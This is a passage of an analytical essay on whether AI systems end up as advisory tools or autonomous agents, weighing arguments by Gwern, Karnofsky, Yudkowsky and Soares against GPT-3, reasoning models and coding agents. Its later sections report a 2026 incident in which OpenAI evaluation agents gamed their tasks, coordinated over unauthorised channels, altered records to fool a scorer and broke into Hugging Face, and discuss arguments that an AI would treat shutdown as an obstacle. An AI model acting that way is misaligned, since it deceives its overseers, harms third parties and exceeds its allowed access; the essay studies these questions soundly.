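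The pressure to remove the person also grows as the machine improves. Before the tenfold improvement, removing the person would have doubled the firm's speed. Afterward, review takes 0.5 of the remaining 0.55 units of time, so removing the reviewer makes the process eleven times faster. Gwern argues that a firm may well then accept an AI that is worse than the person in many ways, so long as it is faster or cheaper. He was therefore not very surprised by the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software placed unintended orders. Firms in that business could not stay profitable with many people checking trades, so people had trouble stepping in when something went wrong.

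Amdahl's law assumes that each step waits for the one before. This holds for a high-speed trader, but an office that handles insurance claims can hire ten reviewers and clear ten times as many claims. Each claim still takes as long as before, but the main reason to remove people is now their wages rather than the delay. The trading firm could have its reviewer check only one decision in ten. With the faster machine, this would cut the average time per decision to 0.1 units, a tenth of what it was at the start. But the AI would then carry out the other nine decisions without anyone's approval, so it would be an agent for most of its work.

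Gwern also thinks that people eventually stop adding anything useful to a program's decisions. His best example is "advanced chess", in which human players may consult chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not even grandmasters did well by picking among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings for the programs beforehand. This is good evidence that a human check can become worthless, but chess suits the argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so nobody needs a person to notice that the program is pursuing the wrong goal.

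Gwern says that laws, unusual circumstances, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many copies fail at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them will always be there. He expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the competition claim hard to refute, because almost any organisation that keeps a person in charge could count as an exception. A fair test needs a field where agents work about as well as tools and no law forbids them.

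### Google Maps as a "secret agent"

Gwern also disputes Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, Google Maps. Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users to get them to use Maps more. Drivers follow the directions, often without thinking, and their phones report the resulting traffic back to Google, so the system affects the roads, observes the effect and adjusts. Gwern suggests that Maps may have become a "secret agent", with a hidden goal that nobody deliberately gave it.

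This is a useful warning about judging a product by its interface, but it uses the word "agent" very broadly. Google, a company with employees, wants more traffic and chooses the experiments. If every product that a company tunes by watching its customers is an agent, agents had already won before anyone built a capable AI, and the competition claim is not a forecast.

His YouTube example is stronger. YouTube's recommender originally predicted which video a user would watch next. The company then introduced a version that used reinforcement learning to also account for how a recommendation affects what the user does later. In a 2019 talk, its lead developer called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the system could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering familiar material. The user still picks from a list, so the recommender is a tool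 by Karnofsky's test. Karnofsky had expected a tool to have no reason to manipulate anyone, but YouTube trained this one to change what users do, and had a commercial reason to do so.

### Why acting might make a program cleverer

Gwern claims that a program will predict better if it can act, which is less obvious than the claim that an agent benefits from predicting well. He counts as action not only physical movement, such as moving a robot arm, but also a neural network's choices about which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute before answering, which examples to learn from next, or which experiment to run.

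A program can need far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within 1% of the possible range. With results from random temperatures, it needs on the order of a hundred. If it can pick the temperatures, it tests the midpoint, discards the half of the range that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Seven tests are enough, because halving the range seven times leaves less than 1% of it. In simple cases like this, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the error the user will accept. Gwern takes this result from a survey by Burr Settles, who researches "active learning", the study of programs that choose their own data.

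He also gives examples from games and robotics. DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then had AlphaGo play against itself, which made it better than any human. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to certain hopeless strategies, because competent players never use them and so the records don't include replies to them. A recording of a robot arm moving at random will probably contain no successful grips, so a program can't learn to grip from it.

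These examples are good evidence that exploration helps. But Gwern uses "action" so broadly that it is unclear what they imply for tool AI. Karnofsky never ruled out a tool that concentrates on one part of its data or thinks longer about a hard question. GPT-3 uses "attention", which weights some words in a text more than others and is one of the main items on Gwern's list. A program can do this and still leave every decision to a person. The intelligence claim is a problem for tool AI only if the useful actions include ones that affect the outside world, or if training a program to act well gives it goals that it keeps when it is supposed to be giving advice.

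### The proof that agents cannot do worse

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. Tools are therefore a special case of agents, and an agent can do better than a tool where acting helps.

The logic is sound, but it shows only that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. Gwern acknowledges that the two could be equally good. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time to benefit from its exploration.

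More importantly, a company can't choose from all possible programs, only from those its training method finds with the money and computing power it has. Suppose the best possible agent would score 100 on some test and the best possible tool 90. If a year of training would produce an agent that scores 30 or a tool that scores 70, the company will build the tool, and the proof will still be correct. Gwern admits in the same essay that his methods are harder to implement, may need more data and can take much more computing power to train. He expects agents to do better in the long run, by a margin that probably grows as computers and data sets do. The intelligence claim is therefore a reasonable forecast of where AI ends up, but not of what would arrive first, which was GPT-3.

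### What GPT-3 did to the intelligence claim

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took GPT-3 more seriously than most people did when it appeared. He pointed out that it had learned to do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams from prediction alone. He had thought the benefits of size might tail off at around 100 billion parameters, so he was surprised that GPT-3, which was well past that size, was still improving at the expected rate.

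His essay on tool AI had given readers little reason to expect this. Gwern wrote that a tool AI "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", because it can only make its best guess from a fixed set of data. He thought collecting more data probably wouldn't help much, since the tool would get more of what it already had. GPT-3 comes close to a direct test of this argument, because OpenAI did not let the model choose its documents, run experiments or earn rewards. Yet prediction from fixed data went much further than the intelligence claim suggested.

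Gwern's defenders can reply that web text is unusual data because the people who wrote it had already run the experiments, lost the games and asked the follow-up questions, so GPT-3 learned from their exploration. Gwern already made part of this argument in the essay, writing that records of human Go games teach a program far more than randomly generated boards. I find the reply a convincing explanation of GPT-3's success.

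 This reply changes the claim, though, because it only requires that somebody explores, and that need not be the AI.

In 2020 Gwern described the balance between prediction and action using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's cake analogy, in which prediction from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He took GPT-3 as a sign that the cake was finally rising, and called such models a big part of general AI but not the whole of it. This is in some tension with his essay arguing that agents would win, where he wrote in the summary that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". But he also wrote there that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and recommended it for learning to control complex things.

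### Prediction that turns into action

After GPT-3, Gwern added a remark to the essay beside Bostrom's claim that a powerful tool's internal search may behave like an agent. He wrote that this had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. He added that imitating agents is itself a form of reinforcement learning, one that learns from old records instead of fresh attempts. His example was the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021.

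The Decision Transformer is the same general type of network as GPT-3, but it learns from records of games and simulated robots instead of web pages. Each record lists, for every moment, the situation, the action taken, and the total reward still to come. The network learns to predict the action from the rest. To make it play, a user enters the reward they want, say 100 points, and the network predicts what a player who went on to score 100 would do now. Other software carries out that action. If the action earns 10 points, the target falls to 90, and the network predicts the next action.

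The network learns to play without trial and error, and on several standard tests it did about as well as methods designed for learning to act from old records. It can also combine parts of different records. In one demonstration, the researchers trained it on random walks through a small set of connected points, and it could then find short routes by predicting what a walker with a high score would do.

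An important weakness of the network is that it predicts what successful players did rather than what causes success. Suppose the records include many people who bought lottery tickets, a few of whom won. If asked for a very high reward, the network will predict buying a ticket, because that is what the people with very high rewards did. A planner that weighed the odds would not buy one.

The Decision Transformer is good evidence that little separates predicting from acting, since a predictor becomes an agent once someone gives it a target and connects its output to something. It is weaker evidence for hidden planning. Bostrom was worried that a program would pursue its own aims while working out an answer, but here the user openly supplies the target. GPT-3's role-play has the same limitation. It showed that a model can write an agent's part without being designed to, but not that the model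 was planning anything behind the text.

### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

In November 2021, when someone asked how Karnofsky's 2012 objections looked almost ten years on, Gwern replied that his rebuttal "still basically stands". His main evidence was about armed drones. He had predicted that promises to keep people in control of them would collapse. He now wrote that fully autonomous drones had apparently killed people in Libya, and that the US Department of Defense had retreated from its promise that a human would authorise every action.

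The Libyan report is weaker evidence than this suggests. In it, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel wrote that remotely piloted combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down and attacked the troops, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The "or" leaves unclear which weapon made which attack, and the panel's account of the pursuit reports no death from an autonomous strike. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, though the experts implied that some probably had. Gwern was right to write "apparently", but he treated the case as confirming his forecast when it was only consistent with it.

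Better evidence came later, when a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test from about 2024 in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reported that there were ten drones and named a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who had spoken about them at a press event. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), if the story is true, it would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. This implies that the Libyan case never counted as established. The Ukrainian account also relies heavily on people who make and sell drones and have an interest in making them sound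 effective.

The American promise was weaker than Gwern implied. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is much vaguer than requiring a person to approve each strike. He was probably right that armies would move towards autonomy, but these cases provide little evidence about general AI. A drone that recognises a truck is a narrow program, and one reason to let it attack on its own is that the enemy can jam its radio link, a problem most offices don't have.

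In the 2021 comment, Gwern wrote that few people still proposed simply not letting AI do things, so he would now stress how slippery the line between tools and agents had become. He compared agency to a security flaw in software because it is present by default and hard to keep out of any capable system. In 2016 he had argued that a program needs agency to become very intelligent, whereas in 2021 he argued that a program that becomes very intelligent, even by prediction alone, will pick up agency on the way. Both arguments count against tool AI, but GPT-3 supports the later one much better. He presented this as his old position, although he had replaced some of the support for it.

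### Whether language models lack agency

A sceptic challenged the argument in an online discussion in 2023. He wrote that he had followed it since Karnofsky's essay and had almost accepted it, but that language models had surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, and no alignment theorist he knew of had predicted this. He said he would trust the theorists' warnings more if their theory made good predictions.

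Someone who appears to be Gwern rejected the premise in a reply, saying that language models show "an enormous amount of agency". They write plans without being asked, because people with plans wrote their training text, and they can usefully control robots without further training. The writer also listed what people had done with the models. Within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. Google's LaMDA got access to the live internet not long afterwards. A start-up called Adept set out to turn language models into agents, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT hundreds of plug-ins for browsing, running code and using other services. The writer concluded that all this was exactly as predicted.

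The sceptic answered that a language model will use a tool if given one, but shows no drive to change the world to its liking. It responds to what people type and then stops.

The sceptic used "agency" to mean having a goal and pursuing it unprompted, while the person replying meant being able to carry out a series of steps towards a goal someone else supplies. Both could be right on the evidence of 2023. The list of plug-ins and start-ups strongly supports the competition claim, because people rushed to turn the tool into an agent as soon as they had it, but it doesn't show that the model had goals of its own. The sceptic was also right that the gap counted against the intelligence claim, which had implied that the cleverest programs would be the ones that learned by acting.

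The list also contains more attempts than successes. Public experiments such as AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop, mostly failed at anything complicated, and Amazon hired away Adept's founders in 2024. Another participant defended the argument more cautiously, saying it never implied agents would work immediately, only that people would keep trying to add agency to each new advance. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether agents' advantage would be huge or tiny.

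### Reinforcement learning returns

The intelligence claim began to look more plausible in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. To train one, a company gives a language model problems whose answers software can check, such as math questions or programming tasks with tests. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. This is reinforcement learning, in which each piece of text the model writes is an action and the model is rewarded for a correct answer.

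The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much this can add. It trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and it learned to write out longer reasoning and to go back and correct itself.

Gwern had described both parts of this. He wrote that networks would do better if they could choose to compute for longer on the hard parts of a problem. He also suggested using reinforcement learning to improve a text generator trained by prediction, with the goal of an overall result such as a good translation or a working program. This describes very well how companies would later build reasoning models, and it deserves more credit than the Libyan drones.

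But reinforcement learning worked here because the models had already learned to predict text. As in Gwern's own robot arm example, a program that never succeeds by chance gets no rewards to learn from. A network that starts with random numbers would practically never write a correct proof. A base model sometimes does, because it was trained on many proofs, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given a very large number of attempts per problem, the open base models they tested solved at least as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. That reliability is still very useful to someone who wants one correct answer, and longer training may add more than it did in those experiments.

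How a model learns also doesn't determine how people use it. A reasoning model that solves an equation and shows the solution is a tool AI under Karnofsky's definition, even though it learned by acting and getting rewards. Gwern may therefore be right that the best systems need this kind of training, and people could still use those systems only for advice. The training is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's claim that a tool AI has no motive. He could say that nothing in Google Maps was trying to score well, but a reasoning model is trained by a process that selects for scoring well, and it could learn to satisfy the checker in ways its makers did not intend.

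### Agents and approval buttons

The competition claim has held up better than the intelligence claim, though agents took longer to succeed than early enthusiasts expected. About five years passed between the first attempts to connect GPT-3 to a command line and the point when many people used agents for serious work. Programmers were among the first to adopt them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell coding agents that read a company's files, edit them, run the tests and try again if the tests fail. Many programmers have chosen these agents over chatbots that only suggest code. Programming meets the conditions for a fair test reasonably well, since no law requires a person to type the code and those chatbots are always available.

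They have not all given up control. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025, and by default it asks the user's permission before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something. In that mode, it works much as Karnofsky proposed. But it also has an option to skip these requests, and Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the option's name. The company evidently expected some users to find the requests too slow, for the reason Amdahl's law describes. If an agent takes two minutes to write a change and its user takes twenty to check it, a faster agent will barely help, and the user can save much time only by checking less.

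Human checking may also be less effective than it appears. In a later note to his essay, Gwern wrote that OpenAI had trouble getting good human ratings for GPT-3 and GPT-4, because raters were easily fooled by answers that were fluent but wrong, or that they lacked the knowledge or time to verify. A programmer who approves every request without reading it is in a similar position. The agent still counts as supervised, but it chooses and carries out the actions itself, and this programmer looks the same in the sales figures for coding agents as one who reads every line.

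## Yudkowsky and Soares: why they did not count language models as a refutation

Karnofsky's 2012 essay had mainly targeted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which then had a different name, and GPT-3's passivity gave MIRI's critics a new argument. Yudkowsky and Soares agreed that GPT-3 was not much of an agent. But they thought it was passive because it was still bad at the kind of work that worried them, and they expected AI to become less passive as it got better at that work.

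### The planner that only writes plans down

Yudkowsky explained much of this in online conversations in September 2021, which MIRI published late that year. Soares moderated, and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, asked most of the questions. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything he said there his main argument, because he had chosen his replies to suit Ngo's questions.

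Ngo's initial view was close to Karnofsky's in 2012. He suggested that a system trained mainly to predict things would lack much of the mental machinery people use to pursue goals. It might come to understand the world far better than people do while being much less agentic, and it could then help with alignment research before anyone built something dangerous. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He added that he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex reinforcement learning environments before they could reason. Later reasoning models did need such training, but language models could already reason to some extent without it, so that condition has been only partly met.

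In the next conversation, Ngo proposed a system that makes much better plans than any human and only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show. He imagined a superintelligence that designs microscopic machines and outputs the DNA sequences needed to make them. It could send the sequences straight to a laboratory, or a person could read them and retype them into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the two, and later said that no human could check what so many instructions would do.

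Yudkowsky argued that a strong enough search for plans is dangerous however it is carried out, even by a machine without a mind. His example was a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If its builders would otherwise switch it off, outputs that kill them lead to more paperclips, so the machine may emit those outputs. This responds to Karnofsky's no-motive claim, because the time machine is deadly without having any motive to harm people. Armstrong had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

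Soares added an example in his notes on the conversation. Suppose an AI gives someone a start-up plan that makes its owner rich almost every time anyone tries it. To work so reliably, the plan must include ways to spot competitors, find their weak points and recover from surprises. These corrections keep the plan on course, but they would work equally well for a different goal. They also make the plan hard to stop, because a person who interferes is one more disturbance to correct for. Soares thought this was still true if a person and an AI reviewed the plan together at every step, because they would succeed only by constantly correcting course.

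Soares's argument is persuasive about plans that work, but it leaves out a safeguard that matters to the case for tool AI. A person who reviews each step can refuse to continue or choose another target. The owner of the start-up, for example, can decide that being rich is not worth what the next step requires. The argument rules out this safeguard only if the person cannot tell where the plan is heading.

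### How dangerous a written plan would be

Ngo suggested a weaker version in which the planner works only on imaginary situations. Given a description of a situation and a goal, the system says what would achieve the goal there, without trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky said that such a system would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", if anyone could build it. He worried that if its owner described the real world to it, the same program would produce powerful plans for the real world. Soares pointed out that describing a plan still differs from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was one line of code away from doing both, much as Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011.

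Ngo also hoped that training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design such tiny machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators. When Ngo suggested limiting the system to short, general plans, Yudkowsky wrote a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. That plan is general and perfectly safe, but useless. He argued that if a short plan really would save the world, the reason people had not already thought of it will be that finding it took a great deal of dangerous thinking.

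Yudkowsky judged each proposal by whether it could produce what he called a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. An assistant that finds cheap flights or drafts contracts is useless by that standard. His argument therefore does little to refute the claim that most AI will be advisory. It is much stronger against Karnofsky's usefulness claim, because Yudkowsky regarded alignment research as among the most dangerous jobs to give a machine. An AI that does it well has to write AI code and may need to understand human psychology in detail.

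Yudkowsky made one exception, for proving mathematical theorems. He thought an AI might become superhuman at this without becoming an agent, because a computer can check a proof and the AI never needs to model people or the physical world. He said that if there were a theorem whose proof would save the world, he would switch to that research at once. Science seemed more dangerous to him because scientists make hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them. So he did not hold that all difficult thinking requires an agent, and an AI that only proved theorems would not refute him.

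Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended written plans better than Ngo had. A plan that people carry out can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it leads, so keeping people in that role raises the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes dangerous. Shah thought there was a fair chance that AI could do what was needed before it could write plans that fool everyone who follows them. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because he thought any AI able to write a plan powerful enough to save the world would already be past that level. Neither man had measurements showing which ability would come first, and GPT-3 couldn't provide them because its plans for saving the world did not work at all.

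Tallinn read the September conversations and left a few short comments, none of them about tools. He mostly defended rule-following agents, which he thought people are right to trust because they are easier to predict. Karnofsky joined later conversations in the series but not this debate, in which Ngo made the case closest to Karnofsky's old one.

### What surprised them about GPT-3

Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "a complicated story". He thought it worked through a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, whereas people solve problems with deeper methods that carry over from one subject to another. He often argued that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones, because the skills are almost the same. He thought advanced research and steering the world towards a goal overlapped just as much, but only in a system that had learned the deep methods. Since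 he thought GPT-3 had not learned them, he concluded little from its passivity.

Yudkowsky suspected, though he said he could be wrong, that making models like GPT-3 larger would not by itself produce general AI. One reason was that GPT-3 had no setting its owner could increase to get better results. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, chooses better moves if its owner lets it search further ahead, and Yudkowsky expected the first really dangerous AI to have a similar setting. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models have one, since they usually do better when they can reason for longer. But they are still language models, and they began as the kind of network he had suspected would not become general AI just by being made larger. He was right that something had to be added to prediction, but he probably underestimated how much prediction would contribute.

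Yudkowsky admitted to some surprise. In 2008 he had debated AI with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that a system would need separate training for many different subjects. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and carried its learning across more subjects than even he had argued for. He had also focused on AI that improves itself, but abilities had then grown a great deal without self-improvement. He said he may have missed something here because he had only looked for mistakes in the direction Hanson was pushing. Soares was also surprised by how far shallow patterns had gone. He accepted that he might be surprised again, but still predicted that shallow patterns would not be enough to save or destroy the world.

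Both men thus changed their minds about how much a simple network can learn, but still believed that great ability and the pursuit of goals arrive together. This is a reasonable response to GPT-3 if that belief really implied that a model like it would be passive.

In 2023 Yudkowsky gave another reason not to be reassured by training on text. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a program trained to predict human writing is not inherently limited to human intelligence. For example, a scientist who writes the results section of a paper records what happened in the laboratory, while a program predicting that section must work out what would have happened. This does not show that a predictor will have goals, but it removes one reason to think that a predictor must stay too weak for it to matter whether it has them.

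### Wanting without feelings

By late 2023, people were asking when those who had expected agents would admit that language models did not want much. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* that language models' lack of wants and their weakness at long projects were more or less the same fact. His examples of such projects included a new large-scale engineering project and a long series of novels with heavy foreshadowing.

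Soares defined wanting by behaviour. In his sense, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. A blender does not want to blend apples, but if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to talk about its goals, even if they knew nothing about its insides. A chess program already wants to win in this sense, because it gets to checkmate against almost any moves its opponent tries. Wanting is also a matter of degree.

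Soares argued that long tasks require this behaviour because obstacles keep disrupting plans. A system that turns to something new at each obstacle will rarely finish what it started. Soares gave no numbers, but a simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose a project has 50 obstacles and failing at any one of them means failing the project. A system with a 95% chance of getting past each obstacle and returning to its aim finishes about 8% of such projects (0.95⁵⁰). At 99%, it finishes about 61%. Because a small gain in persistence makes a large difference over a long project, companies that want AI to handle such projects will select for persistence, whether or not they think of it as wanting.

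Soares then made another claim, admitting that he gave even less argument for it. He said the AI has to pursue some target persistently, but this need not be the target its makers trained it on or the one they ask for. Evolution selected early humans for having many descendants, but they wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, even if an observer might have thought they wanted descendants. Later humans invented birth control. An AI might similarly end up with a complicated mix of aims that happened to produce good performance in training. Soares wrote that if its owners then discovered this and tried to shut it down, they would be "just another wrench" thrown into its plans.

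He therefore predicted that more capable systems would return to their aims after setbacks and find ways around obstacles. More tentatively, he predicted that those aims would differ from what people asked for, and that people would eventually be among the obstacles.

Readers objected that a system could meet Soares's definition of wanting without having a lasting goal of its own. For example, someone could ask a language model how to achieve a goal given everything that has gone wrong so far, and connect the answers to software that carries them out. The combination would want the goal in Soares's sense, but if the user asked for something else tomorrow, it would pursue that instead. A defender of the essay replied that an AI which wanted whatever its user asked for would be very safe but would still want things, and that people should settle whether wanting comes with ability before they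 argue about whether they can control it. One commenter on Soares's essay thought that language models already wanted things to some degree when properly trained and run as agents.

The defender makes a fair reply but concedes a lot. If wanting includes the harmless kind, Soares's near-tautology is probably true and not very alarming, and the danger depends on the claim that he hardly argued for. A later review published with the essay lists several ways things could still go well. An AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict, as people can. Its makers might manage to shape its wants so that betraying people never looks attractive. Or people could resist the economic pressure to build AI that completes long projects by itself, and keep humans in the loop. That last option is essentially tool AI, and Soares does not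 argue in the essay that it would fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a machine can learn to predict what people write without coming to think or care as people do, so a model's friendly words are poor evidence of friendly aims. They also argue that companies then train models to succeed at tasks, which strengthens whatever makes a machine act as though it wants to succeed. One of their examples is a 2024 security test of o1 in which a fault made the task impossible to complete as intended, and o1 found another way to get the answer instead of giving up.

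### Did GPT-3 test any of this?

The best objection to MIRI's position is that it seems compatible with any outcome. If GPT-3 had schemed and resisted its users, Yudkowsky and Soares would surely have counted this as evidence for their view. When it was passive instead, they said it was too weak to be anything else.

How far Yudkowsky and Soares should have updated on GPT-3 depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody thinks MIRI's view is as likely as a rival view on which intelligence does not bring goals with it. On the rival view, a model like GPT-3 has a 95% chance of being passive. If the chance is 80% on MIRI's view, a passive GPT-3 should raise the rival's probability from 50% to 95/(95 + 80), or about 54%. If the chance is only 30%, the rival's probability should rise to 76%. Soares could fairly claim something like 80% in 2023, but MIRI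 does not appear to have published a figure before 2020, so nobody can say how much the institute should have updated.

In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for impressive predictions that the theory had made in advance, because he could not tell whether Yudkowsky's idea of goal-directed reasoning was precise enough to predict anything. He compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which its believers can apply to almost any event afterwards. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. In his view, people trust calculus as mathematics, not because it predicted a new planet, and they ask separately whether the planets move in a way that it describes.

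The comparison helps Yudkowsky less than he seems to have thought. Physicists can say exactly which measurements would show that a planet does not follow a given equation, but nobody had an equally clear way to tell whether an AI was close to the ideal planner Yudkowsky had in mind. The same problem came up in the comments on Soares's essay. One commenter predicted that AIs would write books with foreshadowing without having general goals that carry over between situations, and offered to work out a bet on it. Another replied that people were many scientific insights away from being able to define such a bet. That may be true, but then it is hard to see how Soares could be confident that the correlation holds.

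Still, Soares wrote that it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, if AI succeeded at long tasks without behaving more as if it wanted things. GPT-3 could not be used to test this because it failed at long tasks. Later systems can be, at least for the part about persistence.

Ordinary benchmarks provide some early evidence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Soares would expect this, but better models tend to do better on most tests, so two scores can rise together without one ability depending on the other. Adapting to a changed task is also only a small part of what he means by wanting.

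### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A more dramatic test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave each agent its own task and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation. Some agents found a way to communicate, worked together to cheat, and eventually broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

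OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the other was from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had discovered early on how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had got the answers honestly. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

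These agents showed the persistence that Soares described. Many of them could not use the proper route, but they kept pursuing the same goal. When an attempt failed, they tried another, and they passed unfinished work to later agents, so a project could outlast the agents that started it. They behaved very differently from GPT-3, which was passive, and AutoGPT, which was inept. They show that language models are not passive by nature, as early chatbots might have suggested.

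It is less clear how far ability alone explains the behaviour. OpenAI called the main model involved a "highly-persistent internal model", which suggests that it was unusually persistent even among OpenAI's models. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Two very capable models might therefore differ greatly in persistence, though each model's share of the activity also depends on how many copies of it were running. Greenblatt also noted that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that did so got better scores, training would have strengthened the habit.

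Soares could reply that this is how he expected persistence to arise, since training for success rewards whatever gets around obstacles. But how persistence arises still matters for choosing between his view and its rivals. If it comes automatically with the ability to do long tasks, developers can't avoid it in models that have that ability, but if it depends heavily on what they reward, they may be able to train a model that works hard at a task and stops when it has no honest way to continue.

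The incident also doesn't show how common the behaviour is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues analysed only those that used the message board. At least one agent that understood what the others were doing refused to take part. In the report's paraphrase of its reasoning, the agent described the activity as malicious.

### What the agents were after

The evidence about goals is harder to interpret. OpenAI wanted to know whether its agents could exploit the flaws, and many pursued a passing score by any available means. That fits Soares's claim that an AI's target may differ from the one people intended. But a passing score is very close to what the agents had been asked for, and very unlike the strange, tangled aims he thinks likely in the long run. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They altered some of their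 own records, mostly to influence the scorer.

A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task. Cotra, one of the investigators, describes behaviour in the essay that this does not explain very well. Agents often helped others when it did nothing for their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that could make them fail, and several ended their runs early so that the group could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. The agents may have acquired a shared aim, or training may have rewarded teamwork. They may also have been imitating how people behave in teams, since they learned from human writing, and Cotra remarks that they put pressure on one another in a very human way.

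The agents that ended their runs also bear on MIRI's argument about shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to resist shutdown as a means to its goal, not because it values its own survival, so an agent that stops because others will carry on the work is consistent with their view. A real test would be a person trying to stop the whole group. OpenAI, at least, did not try this during the attack, because it learned of the breach only a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nobody knows whether the agents would have given in or treated OpenAI's staff as another obstacle.

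Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She bases this on the number of agents, their cooperation and the ambition of their projects, and admits that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. This is her own judgment, though she had read much more of the evidence than most people who might disagree with her. But the investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, too much to read in full, and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse them, though they said these systems were often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acts.

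The most important limit for the dispute about tool AI is that OpenAI had set these systems up as agents, so their behaviour is not direct evidence about a system that writes a plan and waits. Yudkowsky's claim that such a system would be almost as dangerous remains untested. Testing it would require an AI that can write plans too powerful for people to understand, and people would have to follow one of those plans.

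## The view that language models fit neither category

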